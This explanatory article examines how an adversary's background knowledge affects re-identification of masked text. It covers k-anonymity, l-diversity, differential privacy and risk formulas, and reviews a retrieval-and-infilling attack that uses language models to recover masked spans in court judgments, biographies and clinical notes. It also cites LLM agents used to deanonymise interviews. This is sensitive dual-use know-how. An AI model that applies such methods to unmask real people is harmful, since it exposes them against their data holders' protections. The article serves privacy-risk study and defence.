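# How an adversary's background knowledge determines the risk of re-identification from masked text

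## What does it take to put a name back on a masked text?

Re-identification means working out whom a text is about, or who wrote it, after someone has removed the identifying details. Hospitals, courts and companies remove these details so that they can share records with researchers, publish judgments or train AI models without exposing the people involved. How well this works depends partly on the text and partly on the adversary, the usual term for anyone who tries to undo the removal. A stranger who has only the masked text may fail to identify anyone, while a relative, or a clerk with access to the original files, may do it within a minute. Background knowledge is everything the adversary can draw on besides the masked text, from public websites to the unmasked original.

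Privacy researchers sort identifying details into two kinds. A direct identifier, such as a full name or a phone number, identifies one person on its own. A quasi-identifier fits many people on its own but may fit only one when combined with others. *Anonymisation Models for Text Data* (Lison, Pilán and colleagues, 2021) gives gender, nationality and city of residence as examples. The distinction depends on the setting. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that a date of birth is normally a quasi-identifier but can work as a direct identifier within a small group. Quasi-identifiers are much more common in real documents. *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (Papadopoulou, Lison and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in which annotators marked personal details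 by hand. They classed 63% of the marked text as quasi-identifiers and 4.4% as direct identifiers, and saw no need to mask the rest.

Masking a detail means putting a placeholder where it stood, and the hidden stretch of text is called a masked span. *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques* (Ochs and Habernal, 2026) uses "masking" only for meaningless placeholders such as asterisks and "replacement" for placeholders that give the type of detail, but most experimenters call both masking.

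De-identification means masking or altering identifying details, though someone may still be able to find the person. Anonymisation is a stricter legal standard, met only when nobody can identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used. Under the US health privacy law, HIPAA, a hospital can de-identify a record by removing 18 listed types of detail. European data protection law has no such list, so a hospital there has to consider anything in the text that could lead to the patient. Lison and colleagues warn that many authors use the two words interchangeably, so a dataset with "anonymised" in its title may only be de-identified.

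### An invented hospital note

Suppose a doctor writes this:

> Edda Farrow, aged 61, church organist, of Wexcombe, came to Holm Street Hospital on 3 March 2024 after a fall from the organ loft during a rehearsal. An X-ray showed a broken left wrist. Her twin sister drove her home the next morning.

Before sharing it, the hospital masks six spans:

> NAME, aged AGE, OCCUPATION, of TOWN, came to HOSPITAL on DATE after a fall from the organ loft during a rehearsal. An X-ray showed a broken left wrist. Her twin sister drove her home the next morning.

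Any reader can make a fair guess that the masked occupation is "organist", because the person rehearses in an organ loft. Working out the original words behind a masked span is called span recovery. But the adversary still has no way to tell which female organist with a twin sister the text describes.

Suppose a radiographer at the hospital has a log that lists only a patient number, the injury and its cause for each X-ray. If only one entry describes a left wrist broken in a fall from an organ loft, the radiographer can tell that the note belongs to patient 4471. This is linkage, the matching of a masked text to another record, and the radiographer has achieved it without recovering any of the six masked spans or learning a name. Someone with the hospital's full files could link the note to its own original in the same way, by searching for unmasked words such as "organ loft". That match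 would reveal all the masked words, including the name. If the hospital's originals identified patients only by number, the match would still reveal the age, the town and the date, but not the name.

A member of the congregation who saw Farrow fall can name the patient from the first line, without matching it to a second record. She can do this even if she doesn't know Farrow's exact age or which hospital treated her.

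The radiographer's result is called singling out, which means narrowing the possible people to one. Naming also requires attaching that person's name. Singling out matters legally because the European Data Protection Board, or EDPB (2026), asks in its draft guidelines on anonymisation whether someone could distinguish the person and treat them differently. A hospital or an insurer could do that to patient 4471. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) took 24 public interviews with scientists about their use of AI and linked six of the interviews to specific published works, using widely available AI models that could search the web. These links often didn't single anyone out, because a scientific paper usually has several authors. A correct link can therefore leave a short list of names, and Li could tell which author had given the interview in only some cases.

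The note is about Farrow, but a doctor wrote it, and an adversary could try to identify either of them. Authorship attribution looks for the writer. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) defines the task as finding the most likely author of a text from a set of candidates, and habits of style can serve as evidence. Masking the patient's details does little to hide the doctor's style. In an interview or an online post about oneself, the subject and the author are the same person, so an adversary can use both personal details and style to identify them. A text can also have several subjects. Farrow's twin sister is in the note, and anyone who identifies one sister has very nearly identified the other. The 144 court judgments that Oh and colleagues studied mention about four people each, and masking aimed at one main subject left the others substantially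 more exposed.

### Sweeney's voter list

The best-known re-identification involved a table of hospital records. In the 1990s the Group Insurance Commission of Massachusetts, which bought health insurance for state employees, held records on about 135,000 employees and family members. It believed the data was anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. The records had no names but included each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, paid twenty dollars for the Cambridge voter registration list, which had the same three details next to each voter's name and address. She matched the two to put names to diagnoses. *k-anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) gives the example of the state's governor, William Weld. Six people on the voter list had his birth date, three of them were men, and only one of the three lived in his ZIP code.

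Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from the 1990 census that 87% of the US population could be uniquely identified by postcode, birth date and sex. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000, and could not explain why the 1990 figure differed from Sweeney's. Golle also found that replacing the full birth date with the year of birth lowers the share to 0.2%, which is a more useful figure for anyone deciding what to mask.

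*The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) objects that the voter list could not have confirmed the match. The list covered about 55% of Cambridge's residents, and any man missing from it might have shared Weld's birthday and postcode. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in that postcode. If each of the other 173 had a 364 in 365 chance of a different birthday, the chance that Weld was the only match is (364/365)^173, or about 62%. According to Barth-Jones, the identification was secure because of the publicity about Weld's collapse. Weld had collapsed on stage at a graduation ceremony, television stations had repeatedly shown the footage, and newspapers had reported the hospital, tests and diagnosis.

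That objection is stronger against the voter list than as a defence of the data, since it swaps one piece of public background knowledge for another. Sweeney later tested whether news stories could also identify people who were not governors. Data Privacy Lab's summary of the study, *Re-Identification of Washington State's Health Data*, reports that news stories containing the word "hospitalized" matched exactly one record in the state's hospital database in 35 of 81 cases, and that a reporter confirmed matches by contacting the patients. All 81 cases had made the news, so the 43% match rate is a poor guide to the risk for patients whom no newspaper mentioned. However, employers and creditors often know the same kind of facts without a newspaper. Sweeney's *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* reports that Washington State responded by limiting the fields that had made the matching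 possible.

### k-anonymity, and why text resists it

Sweeney proposed k-anonymity as a remedy. A table is k-anonymous if each record has the same quasi-identifier values as at least k−1 others. In the invented table below, the quasi-identifiers are postcode, birth year and sex, and an x replaces the last digit of the postcode.

| Row | Postcode | Birth year | Sex | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
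| 1 | 0213x | 1963 | F | broken wrist |
| 2 | 0213x | 1963 | F | chest pain |
| 3 | 0213x | 1963 | F | asthma |
| 4 | 0214x | 1971 | M | diabetes |
| 5 | 0214x | 1971 | M | diabetes |

Rows 1 to 3 form one group and rows 4 and 5 another. The value of k is the size of the smallest group, which is 2. An adversary who knows that a certain woman born in 1963 is in the table cannot tell which of three rows is hers. If the data holder restored the last digit of the postcodes and row 3 turned out to differ from rows 1 and 2, row 3 would form its own group and k would drop to 1. Even without that digit, anyone who knows that a certain man born in 1971 is in the table learns that he has diabetes, without knowing which row is his. Lison and colleagues call this attribute disclosure, and k-anonymity does not prevent it.

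The method assumes, as Sweeney states, that the data holder can tell which attributes also appear in outside sources. That is plausible for a table with five columns, but Farrow's note has no columns, and no standard list of quasi-identifiers would include the organ loft, the rehearsal or the twin sister. Software that looks for names, places and dates misses such details. Papadopoulou and colleagues give "former patient" and "high speed car chase" as examples. Human readers also disagree about which details are identifying. When several annotators marked the same court judgments, their agreement on which spans were direct identifiers, quasi-identifiers or harmless was 0.46, on a scale where 0 is the level of chance and 1 is perfect.

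Computer scientists have tried to adapt k-anonymity to text. K-safety, one scheme that Lison and colleagues review, keeps a term only if it would also fit at least K−1 other people or things in the protected collection. The data holder therefore needs a complete list of the terms that might be associated with each person or thing, which Lison and colleagues consider unfeasible outside very narrow domains.

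Masking the obvious spans therefore leaves a good deal of personal information in the text. In some of the tests by Oh and colleagues, tools masked over 90% of the annotated identifying spans, but the share of personal details that an AI model could no longer infer was as low as 33%. That score counts nationality and occupation as well as names, so it measures how much an adversary can learn about people, not how many an adversary can name.

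### How studies count success

Exact match is the share of masked spans for which the guess equals the original words. If an adversary guessing the six masked spans in Farrow's note gets the age and date right, gets the name and town wrong, and guesses "organist" for "church organist" and "Holm Street" for "Holm Street Hospital", only the age and date count. Exact match is then 33%, although two more guesses were right in substance. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) therefore also reports token recall, which gives credit for overlapping words.

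Re-identification is usually measured by recall and precision. Suppose an adversary has 100 masked notes whose patients all appear on some public list, names 40 of the patients, and gets 30 right. Recall, the share of findable people correctly found, is 30%. Precision, the share of guesses that are correct, is 75%. An adversary who guesses only when nearly certain will have high precision and low recall, but the people correctly named are still exposed. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports that about 579 volunteers in a public genome project had given their postcode, birth date and sex, and that Sweeney's team named 241 of them. According to AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, 84% of the names were correct, or 97% allowing for nicknames. Precision was therefore high, while recall was between about 35% and 40%.

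In tests of masking software, "recall" instead means the share of identifiers that the software removed. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) criticise this measure in *RAT-Bench* because it weights every identifier equally. A tool that masks five of the six spans in Farrow's note scores 83%, whether it misses her age or her name.

A study may also count a person as "re-identified" without requiring anyone to name them. Krčo and colleagues use the word when a person shares the inferred quasi-identifiers with fewer than five people. *PrivMeSA* (2026), a study of medical AI systems, uses a threshold of ten or fewer matching patients, based on a US Medicare rule against publishing counts below 11.

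Top-10 accuracy is an even looser measure. It is the share of texts for which a program ranks the right name among its first ten candidates. If that happens for 12 of 20 notes, top-10 accuracy is 60%, even if the right name came first only twice. The figure means little unless the reader also knows the total number of candidates. With 85 candidates, ten names picked at random would include the right one about 12% of the time.

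Charpentier and Lison measured both span recovery and naming on 127 masked court judgments, and naming did not improve when span recovery did. With no background documents, one of their models recovered under 1% of the masked spans exactly. With legal summaries and the unmasked text of other judgments, it recovered 14%. Adding these documents took top-10 accuracy for the person's name from 32% to 29%, a difference of four judgments that is best read as no change. The recovered words were nearly all quasi-identifiers, and exact match for direct identifiers stayed below 1%.

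## What can an adversary be assumed to know?

A stranger, a churchgoer and a hospital clerk can all read the same masked note about Edda Farrow, but only some of them can identify her. Anyone quantifying the risk therefore has to decide first what the adversary knows. Researchers' assumptions fall roughly into six levels.

At the lowest level, the adversary has only the masked text, which is enough to guess that the patient is a female organist but not to identify her.

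The next level adds general public sources. In its guidance on de-identifying text, NAV, the Norwegian welfare agency, describes the common assumption that the adversary can use anything published on the web. A parish newsletter wishing the organist a quick recovery from her fall would identify Farrow. Without that newsletter, the adversary would have to search the websites of thousands of churches, because the hospital has masked the town. Public sources can also supply a detail that a dataset lacks. Rodriguez, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating re-identification risks scores in publicly available clinical trial datasets*, examined 70 datasets and found one that recorded only the participants' ages. The article about the trial revealed that they were all women from one region of the UK.

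An adversary may also have other documents from the same archive. Suppose Holm Street Hospital releases a physiotherapist's letter about an organist with a broken left wrist, and the masking software has missed the word "Wexcombe". A reader who compares the letter with the note now knows the town. Tables have the same weakness. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, points out that combining several k-anonymous datasets can remove all their protection.

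An adversary may also know private facts about the target. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* lists neighbours, coworkers, relatives and ex-spouses as people who might have them. The churchgoer who saw Farrow fall is in this group. There may be no record of what she saw, so the hospital cannot check the note against it. Some laws do not protect against such people. Cohen notes that the US student privacy law, FERPA, protects only against someone who lacks "personal knowledge of the relevant circumstances".

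A colleague of Farrow's may instead know that she is in the collection. If Holm Street has released every fracture note from March 2024, the colleague only has to read that month's notes and can ignore any organist who isn't in them. If the collection comes from a specialist clinic, knowing that someone is in it may by itself reveal the diagnosis.

At the highest level of knowledge, the adversary has the original document, as a records clerk might. The adversary then has to match the masked note to its original.

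These levels don't fall into a strict order, because the churchgoer has private facts but no archive, while the clerk has the original but may never have heard of Farrow. In their experiment on court judgments, Charpentier and Lison compared four levels of background documents, none of which included what a neighbour remembers.

### Prosecutor and journalist risk

Statisticians who assess health data distinguish two kinds of re-identification risk by whether the adversary knows that the target is in the data. If the adversary knows, they call the chance of a correct identification prosecutor risk. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario gives the example of parents who know that their teenager took part in a survey. If the adversary doesn't know, the chance is called journalist risk. The imagined journalist wants to prove that re-identification is possible, and can do so by identifying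 anyone in the data.

Each risk has a simple formula:

- Prosecutor risk = 1/f, where f is the number of records in the released data that share the target's quasi-identifiers.
- Journalist risk = 1/F, where F is the number of people in the wider population who share them.

Suppose Holm Street releases its wrist-fracture notes, one per patient, with each patient's town and age band left in. Four of the notes are about women aged 60 to 64 from Wexcombe, where 80 women are in that age band. Only one of the four mentions a twin sister.

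| What the adversary uses | Matching notes (f) | Matching women (F) | Prosecutor risk | Journalist risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, age band, town | 4 | 80 | 25% | 1.25% |
| The same, plus a twin sister | 1 | 2 | 100% | 50% |

F is 2 in the second row because Farrow's twin also lives in Wexcombe and fits the description equally well.

Everyone in the data is also in the population, so F can't be smaller than f, and journalist risk can't exceed prosecutor risk. This is why *The Costs of Anonymization* treats protection against the prosecutor as also covering less knowledgeable adversaries. Data holders set their risk limits on the same scale. *Assessing the risk of re-identification arising from an attack on anonymised data* (Antoniou, Dossena and colleagues, 2022) reports that the limit in the US and Canada is 0.33 (a group of about 3 people) for medical data shared with a highly trusted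 recipient, and between 0.05 and 0.09 (groups of about 20 to 11 people) for public release.

The choice between the two formulas changes how many people appear to be at risk. Averaged over the 70 datasets of Rodriguez and colleagues, 79% of trial participants had a prosecutor risk above 0.2, while 57% had a journalist risk above that threshold. The journalist figure is less reliable because the researchers lacked real population lists. They generated artificial ones at least 15 times the size of each dataset and did not estimate how likely it was that a real matching list existed. They concluded that it might have been better to start with prosecutor risk alone.

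To use either formula, someone must decide which details count as quasi-identifiers, which is harder in a text. Scaiano, Middleton and colleagues (2016), in *A unified framework for evaluating the risk of re-identification*, assumed that a single direct identifier leaked from a medical note always identifies the patient. Suppose software masks 230 of the 250 surnames in 100 notes. Its recall is 92%, but if the 20 missed surnames are in 20 different notes, a fifth of the patients are exposed. On notes from the University of Michigan, the researchers estimated a risk of 0.0074 from direct identifiers.

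For most uses, they also assumed that a detail the software has masked carries no risk. Farrow's note would therefore receive a risk score of zero with all six spans masked, although the churchgoer could still name her.

### Assumptions inside the privacy models

A privacy model is a condition that data must meet before release, and each one assumes something about what adversaries know. With k-anonymity, the data holder states that assumption by listing the quasi-identifiers in advance. Critics have called the list untenable, arguing that nobody can foresee what will turn out to be identifying. Defenders reply that experts are good at working out what information is available elsewhere.

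The 2007 paper by Machanavajjhala and colleagues that introduced l-diversity showed that outside facts can defeat k-anonymity even when the list is right. The three women born in 1963 in the earlier table had diagnoses of a broken wrist, chest pain and asthma. A coworker who knows that one of them is in the table and has neither asthma nor chest trouble can work out that she broke her wrist, even though all three rows share the same quasi-identifiers. *Vulnerability- and Diversity-Aware Anonymization of Personally Identifiable Information* calls this a background-knowledge attack and distinguishes it from a homogeneity attack, which exploits a shared diagnosis like that of the two men with diabetes.

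An adversary's background knowledge can be about a group the target belongs to, rather than the target personally. Kifer's *Privacy* shows a patient table with four people in their twenties from neighbouring postcodes, two with heart disease and two with viral infections. If the hospital blurs the ages and postcodes and removes the nationalities, the four look alike except for their diagnoses. An adversary who is looking for the Japanese patient and knows that heart disease is uncommon among Japanese people would correctly guess a viral infection.

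The remedy, l-diversity, requires each group to contain at least l well-represented values of the sensitive attribute. An adversary then needs roughly l−1 facts to rule out all the wrong values, so the data holder has to guess only how many facts the adversary has, not which ones.

Cohen showed that k-anonymous data can be attacked even when every column is treated as a quasi-identifier. Programs that make data k-anonymous usually try to hide no more than they need to, and an adversary can exploit this. If a program groups two patients and hides their sex, the adversary can infer that one is a woman and the other a man, because the program would have had no reason to hide a value they shared. The adversary needs to understand how such programs work but needs no outside information about the patients. Cohen also used LinkedIn profiles to re-identify three students in a dataset from the online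 learning platform EdX, which experts had made k-anonymous with k = 5.

C-sanitized, which Sánchez and Batet proposed in 2016, replaces the fixed list with an estimate. The data holder states what needs protecting, in this case Farrow's identity. A program then estimates how much each term in the text reveals about her, based on how often the two appear together on the web. Lison and colleagues explain that the measure is pointwise mutual information:

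PMI(c, t) = log₂ [ p(c, t) / (p(c) × p(t)) ]

Here p(c) is the share of web pages that mention Farrow, p(t) is the share that contain the term, and p(c, t) is the share that do both. Imagine a web of one million pages, where 10 mention Farrow, 50 contain "organ loft" and 5 do both. The PMI is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. The highest possible value is log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, reached when every page with "organ loft" also mentions Farrow. Any term or combination of terms that reaches the maximum identifies her unequivocally and must be removed.

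This can catch phrases that no standard list would include. But it assumes that the web contains everything the adversary knows. If nobody has written about Farrow and the organ loft, the statistics won't connect them, and the phrase stays in the text for the churchgoer to read. Lison and colleagues add that accurate co-occurrence figures are hard to obtain.

In 2015, Domingo-Ferrer, Ricci and Soria-Comas avoided estimating the adversary's knowledge by proposing a maximum-knowledge attacker, who holds both the complete original dataset and the released version. This attacker has nothing left to learn from the data, so the only test is whether they can match the two. *Protecting Privacy of Shared Epidemiologic Data without Compromising Analysis Potential* uses the same kind of comparison because an intruder's knowledge is hard to guess, and warns that the results overestimate the actual risk.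 NAV recommends the test for text too, but concedes that someone with the originals would normally have no need to re-identify anything.

If even this adversary can't match Farrow's note to its original, the churchgoer probably can't recognise it either. But if the match succeeds, a stranger may still be unable to find her.

### Differential privacy

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the standard that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they could not learn without it. Cynthia Dwork later proved that no useful release can meet this standard. Suppose a friend knows that Farrow waited 20 minutes longer than the average patient at Holm Street. When the hospital publishes its average waiting time, the friend learns how long Farrow waited. Deleting her record first would hardly change the average, so it would not protect her. *From Statistical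 Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) states the general result that any release containing information will break Dalenius's standard for some possible outside knowledge.

Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a more modest promise. It limits how much difference one person's data can make to what the hospital publishes. The hospital adds random noise to its results so that, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any result w,

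P(result w from D) ≤ e^ε × P(result w from D′)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values are stricter.

Suppose the hospital publishes a noisy count of patients injured in falls. An adversary knows every other patient's record and thinks there is a 50% chance that Farrow is in the count. With ε = 0.1, the published number can multiply the odds by at most e^0.1, or about 1.105, so the adversary's confidence can rise to at most 52.5%. With ε = 4, the factor is about 55, and confidence could reach 98%. The strength of a differential privacy guarantee therefore can't be judged without knowing ε.

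This approach is appealing because the hospital doesn't have to list quasi-identifiers or guess what an adversary might have learned from newsletters or neighbours. Even if the adversary knows everything about everyone else, Farrow's own record adds only a limited amount to what they can learn.

### Why privacy has "no free lunch"

Kifer and Machanavajjhala argued in 2011 that this promise covers less than people tend to think. *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (Machanavajjhala, 2012) presents their theorem to students: nobody can guarantee both privacy and any usefulness without assumptions about how the data arose and what the adversary knows. Suppose, for example, that an infection has reached Farrow's choir, which has 80 members, and the hospital wants to publish how many of them caught it.

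1. If the published number is to be of any use, it has to come out differently in at least some different situations. At a minimum, readers should be able to tell an outbreak of 80 cases from no outbreak.
2. Choose a secret, such as whether Farrow caught the infection. Before publication the adversary thinks the chances are even.
3. Without assumptions about the data, the hospital has to allow for the possibility that the secret goes together with the difference in step 1. Perhaps the choir rehearsed in a small closed room, so that either everyone caught the infection or nobody did, and the adversary knows this.
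4. The hospital adds noise with ε = 1, which leaves the published number within 3 of the truth about 95% of the time. It publishes 79. The adversary is now practically certain that Farrow was infected.
5. To prevent this, the hospital would need noise about as large as the choir itself. Then nobody could tell 80 cases from none, and the number would be useless.

The same argument works for any secret with k possible answers if the published result can distinguish k situations. Machanavajjhala calls the alternative in step 5 assumptionless privacy, which requires noise proportional to the size of the database.

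The hospital has satisfied differential privacy throughout, since removing Farrow's record would change the true count by only one. The adversary learned about her from the other 79 singers, and would have done so even if she had refused to take part. This is acceptable if privacy means protecting people from the consequences of contributing their data, but it is a breach if privacy means stopping adversaries from finding things out about Farrow. Machanavajjhala shows that differential privacy does give this second kind of protection against adversaries who believe that people's records are independent of one another, but the choir members' records are not independent.

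Such connections are common in medical texts. If Farrow and her sister are identical twins, a note about the sister's inherited disorder reveals a good deal about Farrow, even if Farrow's own note is removed. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) partly reconciles the two positions by showing that differential privacy and Kifer and Machanavajjhala's assumption-free alternative can both be written as limits on a single measure of what an adversary can infer.

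Earlier publications can also create connections of this kind. In one of Machanavajjhala's examples, a data holder adds noise to the four cells of a table, whose true counts are 2, 2, 2 and 8, and publishes the results. The exact row and column totals, 4 and 10, are already public, as the law or a contract sometimes requires. An adversary can estimate the last cell in four ways: by reading its noisy figure directly, by subtracting the noisy figure beside it from 10, by subtracting the one above it from 10, and by adding 6, the difference between the totals, to the noisy figure in the opposite corner. Averaging the four estimates cancels much of the noise. A large table provides enough estimates for the adversary to reconstruct the counts with high precision.

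### The cost in readable text

The noise that differential privacy adds does little harm to a count of several thousand patients, but a doctor who reads a note needs to know which wrist was broken. Lison and colleagues point out that differential privacy can't be applied by editing only the personal details in a document. Some programs rewrite whole texts under a differential privacy guarantee. According to NAV, their output differs markedly from the original in both form and content, and they are well suited to producing synthetic text, for instance to train language models. A hospital that wants to share a particular patient's history, however, needs a text that preserves that history.

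Differential privacy can be impractical even for tables. Lundberg, Narayanan and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy, ethics, and data access*, describe how they prepared data on 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each, for a research competition. They considered differential privacy but rejected it because the known methods for generating artificial data worked with far fewer variables, and letting researchers send queries to a protected server would have restricted their analyses too much. Narayanan had asked colleagues to imagine Lex Luthor, Superman's enemy, spending billions on his own census of every child born in the same cities and years. No detailed dataset could withstand such an adversary, so the team asked who would realistically have both the knowledge and the motive to re-identify families, and attacked their own data to see what such a person could do. Clifton and Tassa,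 in *On Syntactic Anonymity and Differential Privacy*, likewise conclude that differential privacy and the k-anonymity family are each suited to some uses.

A compromise for text is to keep the sentence and replace only the sensitive words, drawing each replacement at random under a differential privacy rule, so "organist" might become "violinist". Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, worked out how well an adversary could reverse this. The best possible guess depends on how likely each candidate word is to produce the replacement, how common the candidate is in similar texts, and how well it fits the surrounding words. A reader who sees "violinist" a few words before "organ loft" has good reason to guess "organist".

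Tong and colleagues recovered 50.3% of the replaced words in sentences from film reviews, with ε = 4 for each word. They estimated that an adversary who knew the true word frequencies could recover 52.5%, so their practical attack was close to the limit. The adversary needed only the replacement method, which is usually public, and some similar text that did not include the originals. With about 200 similar sentences the attack recovered 47.3% of the words, and with about 1,600 it recovered 50.8%.

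These figures are for span recovery. The researchers did not try to name anyone or measure how readable the altered sentences were. A data holder can make recovery harder by lowering ε, but each replacement then depends less on the word it replaces. If ε is low enough, "organist" could become almost any word in the replacement list, and the note would no longer make sense to the doctor either.

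## How much more masked text is recovered as background knowledge grows?

Charpentier and Lison measured most directly how background knowledge affects span recovery. They gave one attack program four collections of background documents and measured the share of masked spans it recovered with each. They tested it on court judgments, Wikipedia biographies and clinical notes. Each added set of related documents raised that share by between 0.6 and 23 percentage points, usually by fewer than 5. Adding the original, unmasked text raised it by roughly another 50 to 70 points.

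### How the program fills in a text

Suppose an adversary wants the masked town in Edda Farrow's note. The adversary has a large collection of documents, and one of them is a parish newsletter reporting that the Wexcombe organist is recovering from a fall. The program works in three steps:

1. Document retrieval. A search program compares the whole masked note with every document in the collection and keeps the 100 most similar. The newsletter has to be among them.
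2. Passage retrieval. The program cuts those documents into short passages, and a second search program ranks the passages for each masked span. Charpentier and Lison trained it on Wikipedia biographies to prefer passages that contain the missing words.
3. Infilling. A language model reads the text around the masked span together with the best passages and guesses the missing words.

The program fills all the spans one at a time, writing each guess into the note before moving to another. A guess can therefore help with later spans if it is correct, or lead to more errors if it is wrong.

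Charpentier and Lison tried two language models for the third step. The smaller one, GLM, has 335 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and they trained it to use the retrieved passages. The larger one, Mistral, has about 12 billion, and they used it without training it for this task.

### Results at the four levels

The tests covered 298 Wikipedia biographies, 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and 298 clinical notes. GPT-4 wrote the notes from the simulated medical records of 85 fictional patients. Human annotators chose what to mask in the judgments, and software masked names, dates, numbers and similar terms in the biographies and notes.

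At each level the program had everything from the level before, plus something new:

| Level | Wikipedia biographies | Court judgments | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | No documents | No documents | No documents |
| L2 | 4.7 million articles that are not biographies | 28,569 legal summaries, reports and case notices, plus three generated articles about each test judgment | 1,146 structured patient records, including those of all 85 patients |
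| L3 | Other people's biographies | Other judgments of the court | The other notes, including those about the same patient |
| L4 | The original biography | The original judgment | The original note |

The smaller model recovered these shares of the masked spans exactly:

| Texts | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia biographies | 6.3% | 7.6% | 9.6% | 80.1% |
| Court judgments | 0.8% | 11.3% | 14.3% | 66.0% |
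| Clinical notes | 18.3% | 18.9% | 42.3% | 90.9% |

Charpentier and Lison write in their abstract that the method recovers as many as 80% of masked spans. That figure is for Wikipedia at L4, where the adversary already has the unmasked biography. Without that biography, the method recovered fewer than 10% of spans.

The clinical notes have the highest score at L1 because many of their masked spans are easy to guess. With no documents, GLM recovered 48% of the plain numbers in the notes and 30% of ordinal words such as "first" and "second". It recovered none of the towns and countries and only 0.2% of the people's names. Wikipedia shows the same pattern, with about half of the ordinal words recovered at L1 and under 1% of the names. Recovering a masked span that says a patient took two tablets does not help an adversary find the patient.

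### What the "general" documents contained

Charpentier and Lison call L2 general knowledge, but it contained quite different things in the three tests. The label fits well for Wikipedia, where an article about a battle or a film may mention the person in the masked biography but wasn't written to describe that person's life.

For the court judgments, L2 included a news article, a blog post and a court report about each test case, which Charpentier and Lison had Mistral write from the full text of the judgment. Such detailed coverage is realistic for a famous case, but most people who take a government to court get much less attention. Charpentier and Lison don't report a result without the generated articles, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 0.8% to 11.3% depends on them. For an applicant whom no journalist or blogger wrote about, 11.3% is probably too high.

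For the clinical notes, L2 included every patient's structured record, which GPT-4 had used to write the notes. Holm Street Hospital's equivalent would be its patient database, which a stranger could not consult. Even such strong knowledge raised exact match by only 0.6 points.

L3 also differs between the tests. For Wikipedia and the court, it adds documents that are mainly about other people. The clinical collection has an average of 3.5 notes per patient, so L3 often adds other notes about the same person. The program could then copy Farrow's town from the physiotherapist's letter into the doctor's note. GLM recovered 0.6% of the masked towns and countries in the clinical notes at L2 and 63% at L3. These other notes about the same patient probably explain most of the difference at L3 between the 42.3% recovered for clinical notes and the 9.6% for Wikipedia.

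### Where recovery fails

Charpentier and Lison also measured the two search steps separately, which helps explain the low scores at L2 and L3. The first column of figures below gives the share of masked spans whose original words appeared in the 100 retrieved documents. The second gives the share of those spans for which the top-ranked passage contained the words. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of how often the language model received a top-ranked passage containing the original words.

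| Texts and level | Words in the 100 documents | Of those, words in the top passage | Product | Exact match (GLM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, L2 | 53.4% | 10.6% | 6% | 7.6% |
| Wikipedia, L3 | 60.2% | 14.0% | 8% | 9.6% |
| Wikipedia, L4 | 98.2% | 87.8% | 86% | 80.1% |
| Court, L2 | 64.5% | 37.0% | 24% | 11.3% |
| Court, L3 | 75.1% | 38.0% | 29% | 14.3% |
| Court, L4 | 100% | 86.3% | 86% | 66.0% |
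| Clinical, L2 | 51.0% | 94.3% | 48% | 18.9% |
| Clinical, L3 | 88.2% | 53.7% | 47% | 42.3% |
| Clinical, L4 | 99.8% | 92.6% | 92% | 90.9% |

Passage retrieval is the weak point for Wikipedia. At L2, the retrieved documents contained the missing words for more than half of the spans, but the program seldom ranked the right passage first. An adversary with a better search program might recover much more of the masked text from the same documents.

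However, the product overstates what the model could have used, because a passage can contain the right word by accident. In Charpentier and Lison's example, the word "four" is masked in a sentence about gold medals. A search that found a passage about four unrelated objects would count as successful.

The clinical notes at L2 are the strangest case. Charpentier and Lison suggest that the program may have struggled to retrieve relevant information from the patient records, which are in a format meant for computers. Infilling seems to have been a problem too, because they found that the top passage contained the missing words for about half of the spans, roughly the same share as at L3, where exact match was more than twice as high. GLM had been trained to take answers from Wikipedia prose and may have handled data files poorly. Some passages probably also contained the missing words only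 by chance, since the same small numbers recur throughout a medical record.

Whatever the cause, the 0.6-point gain is a poor measure of how useful a patient database would be, because a clerk with Farrow's record open could easily fill in her name, age and town.

### Direct identifiers and quasi-identifiers

The overall scores for court judgments mostly reflect quasi-identifiers. The published averages imply that only about one masked span in fourteen was a direct identifier, so a program could recover none of the applicants' names and still score above 90%. The next table splits GLM's exact matches for the judgments, first by type of identifier and then by kind of detail.

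| Masked spans in judgments | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct identifiers | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 28.6% |
| Quasi-identifiers | 0.9% | 12.1% | 15.4% | 68.9% |
| People's names | 0.0% | 1.3% | 10.1% | 40.3% |
| Codes, such as case numbers | 0.1% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 18.1% |
| Dates and times | 0.3% | 13.4% | 14.5% | 79.3% |
| Places | 5.1% | 19.8% | 21.3% | 75.4% |
| Demographic details, such as job or age | 9.0% | 20.2% | 24.6% | 64.6% |

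At L3 the model recovered 10.1% of people's names but only 0.8% of direct identifiers, so nearly all the recovered names must have belonged to people other than the applicants. Many were probably officials who appear repeatedly across cases.

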